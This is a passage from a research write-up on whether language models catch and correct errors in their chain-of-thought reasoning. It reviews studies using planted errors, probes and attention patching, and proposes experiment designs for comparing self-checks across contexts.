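Their training experiment is better evidence that a model can learn to write checks that rarely work. They trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on correct solutions by Qwen3-8B, and varied the share of solutions that included a corrected error from 0% to 100%. The trained models solved only about 26% and 44% of the test problems, so they had plenty of errors to catch. But at every share, a right answer followed a wrong one only about 4–6% of the time. However, many of the errors may have been too hard for these models to correct.

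In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in checks of intermediate results, 85–95% of which only confirmed what the model had already written. When they suppressed checks that resembled earlier unnecessary ones, token use fell by up to 20.3% and accuracy stayed about the same. The suppressed checks probably had few errors to catch, so they might still have caught a planted one.

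### Corrections before the first answer

If a model corrects a mistake before stating any answer, Kang and colleagues' measure counts the improvement as part of the first answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for such corrections in 1,260 chains of thought about mathematics, science and debating topics. They used language models to label each step and link it to the earlier steps it built on. On average, reasoning models checked a recent step 19.1 times per chain and a complete answer 6.1 times.

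When a model explicitly corrected a step, the original was right 64% of the time and the replacement 84%. The replacements also led to a correct final answer more often (20% against 5%). Local checks therefore seem to help, but if the labels are accurate, most of the "corrected" steps were already right. The 64% isn't a false-alarm rate, because it leaves out the right steps that the models didn't correct. Some of the originals judged right may also have followed correctly from a mistaken premise, since the language model that judged them was shown only the steps they were linked to.

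Most of the wrong steps (79.6%) were not linked to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6.0% were linked to a correct answer and 14.4% to an incorrect one. If an experimenter plants errors at random steps, failing to catch them may therefore not affect the final answer. It is better to plant each error in a step on which the answer depends, such as the step that identifies the country in a question about its currency.

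These links describe how the text fits together and may not match what affects the model's output. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with a causal measure of how much blocking attention to one step changes the probabilities of a later step's tokens. This measure predicted the links little better than the assumption that each step builds on the steps nearest to it.

### A check that compares only the written numbers

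Bertolazzi and colleagues show how a check can work on one kind of error and fail on another. They planted a wrong number in a one-line addition in three ways:

- In the sum only: "5 + 8 = 16, thus Jane has 13 apples."
- In the final answer only: "5 + 8 = 13, thus Jane has 16 apples."
- In both: "5 + 8 = 16, thus Jane has 16 apples."

The table shows how often each model rejected the wrong solution and also accepted a matching solution without an error.

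| Model | Error in sum only | Error in final answer only | Error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B was nearly perfect when the two numbers disagreed and the worst of the four when they agreed. All four models could do the sums, so a lack of arithmetic ability doesn't explain the failures. Because each score requires two correct verdicts, a low score could come from missed errors or from false alarms. When errors appeared in both places, Qwen-2.5-1.5B strongly tended to accept the wrong solutions.

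The heads that compare the two numbers attend strongly to matching digits. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they include three heads in layer 12 and three in layer 13. When both numbers are 16, these heads attend much as they do for a correct solution, so their attention doesn't reveal the error.

To test whether these six heads affect the verdict, Bertolazzi and colleagues ran the model on solutions with 16 in both places and replaced the heads' attention patterns with those from a solution where only the sum was wrong. The model became much better at rejecting the wrong solutions. As a control, they patched six random heads. They multiplied the copied attention by 3.1, so the experiment shows that the heads can control the verdict, but not how much the verdict depends on them at normal strength. The patch also didn't make the model check the addition, because it only supplied the signal that two numbers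 disagree.

A second experiment supplied the missing sum by copying the activation from layer 22 at the sum's first digit and adding it to layer 1 at the second digit, because a probe could decode the correct sum only in layers above those that compare the numbers. Accuracy improved by around 81%, presumably percentage points, which would take it from 12% to about 93%. Rejecting every solution couldn't have produced this gain, because the model also had to accept the correct ones. Three of the four models improved substantially. Phi-3-Mini did best on these errors without any intervention and was the only model in which a probe could decode the sum fairly well in the middle layers. This fits the idea that the other models compute the sum too late for the check to use it.

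### Planting different kinds of error

Planting an error by changing one number in a solution usually creates a mismatch, because the rest of the text still contains the right number or follows from it. A model's own error is more likely to carry through to its answer, so testing a check on planted errors can make it look better than it is.

A change in the mix of errors can also make an unchanged check seem to fail in a new context. For example, a check might fix 90% of mismatches and 20% of errors that carry through, both for bare questions and after a travel story. Its overall fix rate would still be lower after the story if a larger share of the errors there carried through.

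| Context | Drafts with a mismatch | Drafts with an error carried through | Overall correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 2.5% | 0.5% | 78% |
| After a story | 1% | 9% | 27% |

The overall correction rate falls by 51 points, although the check works equally well on each kind of error. Each kind therefore needs its own rate. For the currency questions, an experimenter could plant the following drafts:

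| Draft | What the check needs to do |
|---|---|
| "Paris is in France. The answer is the yen." | Compare the answer with the stated country |
| "Paris is in Japan. The answer is the yen." | Recall where Paris is |
| "Paris is in France, which uses the peso. The answer is the peso." | Recall France's currency |
| "Paris is in France. The answer is the euro." | Accept the draft |

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) uses a similar design to test a language model that judges mathematical solutions. It makes five versions of each of 720 solutions: the original, one with numerical errors in the reasoning, one without the last quarter of the reasoning, one with a wrong final answer, and one with that wrong answer carried through the whole solution. Researchers can then compare the judge's verdicts on different versions of the same solution. But removing the last quarter leaves a visible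 gap, so a judge might reject that version without following the reasoning.

The tester also needs to check that the planted errors are errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) used a language model to write wrong steps to insert into other models' reasoning. In one example problem, placing a 5 before a two-digit number gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly wrong step sets 500 plus the original number equal to nine times the original minus 12, which is correct. A model that accepted this step and reached the right answer would seem to have recovered from an error.

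### Inserted errors and the model's own

Von Recum and colleagues found that nine reasoning models nearly always recovered from edits to their reasoning, which included false facts, random characters and text from Wikipedia. But the researchers used only problems that all nine models had solved, and they usually left the model's own earlier steps unchanged. The results therefore don't show how well the models catch mistakes on problems they find difficult.

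In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put an arithmetic mistake written by GPT-5 at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. On school mathematics problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55–78%, they finished their reasoning with a wrong conclusion but then gave the right final answer. Counting only the errors that a model openly rejects would therefore greatly underestimate how many it corrects.

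Without planted errors, the smallest of these models gave a right answer after wrong reasoning on 1.9% of problems. This isn't directly comparable with the figure for planted errors, because the model's natural reasoning was wrong on only 17.5% of problems. It therefore repaired about 11% of its natural errors, and the two larger models repaired about 7% and 9% of theirs.

Even this comparison doesn't show that a model is worse at catching its own mistakes than planted ones. Natural errors mostly occur on problems that are hard for the model, while planted errors also fall on easy ones. One way to separate the effect of difficulty from that of the error's source is to choose problems that the model solves about half the time. The experimenter can insert a wrong draft from one of the model's attempts into a new attempt, then compare the result with that of an artificial error of the same kind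 on the same problem.

Phan and colleagues also considered whether the models had ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again. When they hid the question so that a model could use only the reasoning, it still sometimes reached the right answer. But the reasoning may have repeated enough of the question for the model to solve the problem again, so this control doesn't fully rule out that explanation.

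*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) keeps the error the same and changes only where it appears. Models often failed to correct an error in their own output even though they corrected the same error when it came from a user. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which summarises results from 14 open models, reports that adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The models therefore often had the ability to correct the error but didn't use it. An experimenter could add "Wait" in both contexts to see whether a failed check has the same cause. They should also add it after correct drafts to see whether it increases false alarms.

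An inserted error could also affect the output differently from an error the model makes itself, because the model detects that its text has been altered. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) found that models detected alterations with only modest accuracy, even when warned to look for them. They were no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. This makes the concern less serious, although the output might still be affected by an alteration that the model can't report.

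### Noticing an error without fixing it

A model's activations can also carry information about an error that the model doesn't use. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a chain of thought was correct. It scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. But the models rated their confidence in wrong chains at 4.55 out of 5 on average, almost as high as the 4.87 for correct ones. The researchers could not use the signal to fix the errors. The probe already scored 0.79 at the first step, often before the model could have made the decisive mistake, so some of the signal may reflect the problem's difficulty.

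Telling the model about an error tests its ability to correct errors separately from its ability to detect them. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four open models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the mistake was. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write trick questions that met certain rules, then told them which questions had failed. After the models explained the failures and tried again, the average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But the same kind of fault recurred in 97 of the 120 failures that the researchers could classify. Some repetition is likely by chance if one kind of fault is very common.

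A low correction rate in a new context may therefore mean that the check still finds the errors but the model fails to fix them. To test this, the experimenter can tell the model where each planted error is in both contexts. If the correction rate after a travel story then rises to the rate for bare questions, the story was probably interfering with detection.

### Comparing checks between contexts

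Few studies directly compare how a check performs in the context where a model learned it and in a new one. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) comes close by testing how well models judge their own solutions in mathematics, coding, science and instruction following after reinforcement learning. It found that the models' ability to check a full chain of reasoning could get worse even as they got better at solving the tasks. But because the models judged their own solutions, the errors probably differed in kind and difficulty between subjects.

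*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to check its own solutions also made it better at checking another model's. This is evidence that the skill transfers to a new source of errors, though not necessarily to a new subject. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) counts how often different kinds of check appear in each subject, but a model may write more checks without catching more errors.

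The mix of open and silent corrections can differ between problem sets. In Phan and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B openly corrected 42.7% of planted errors on the easier set, GSM8K, and silently recovered from another 20.1%. On MATH500, it openly corrected 81.9% and silently recovered from another 10.8%. The difference between the sets is therefore 39 percentage points for open corrections but 30 for all recoveries. Because the problems and the planted errors also differed, the comparison can't isolate the effect of context.

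The currency questions allow a closer match, because an experimenter can insert the same drafts after a bare question and after a travel story. The experimenter can then distinguish several possibilities by running each draft with and without the check.

| Detection rate | Correction rate with the check | Correction rate without it | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | low | The check works |
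| high | low | low | The check finds errors, but the model can't repair them |
| low | low | low | The check misses this kind of error |
| low | high | low | The check works without openly rejecting the draft |
| any | high | high | The model can recover without the check |

The first row also requires a low false-alarm rate. If, after a story, the check rejects 80% of the wrong drafts and 75% of the right ones, it barely distinguishes between them, even if most of the model's final answers are correct.
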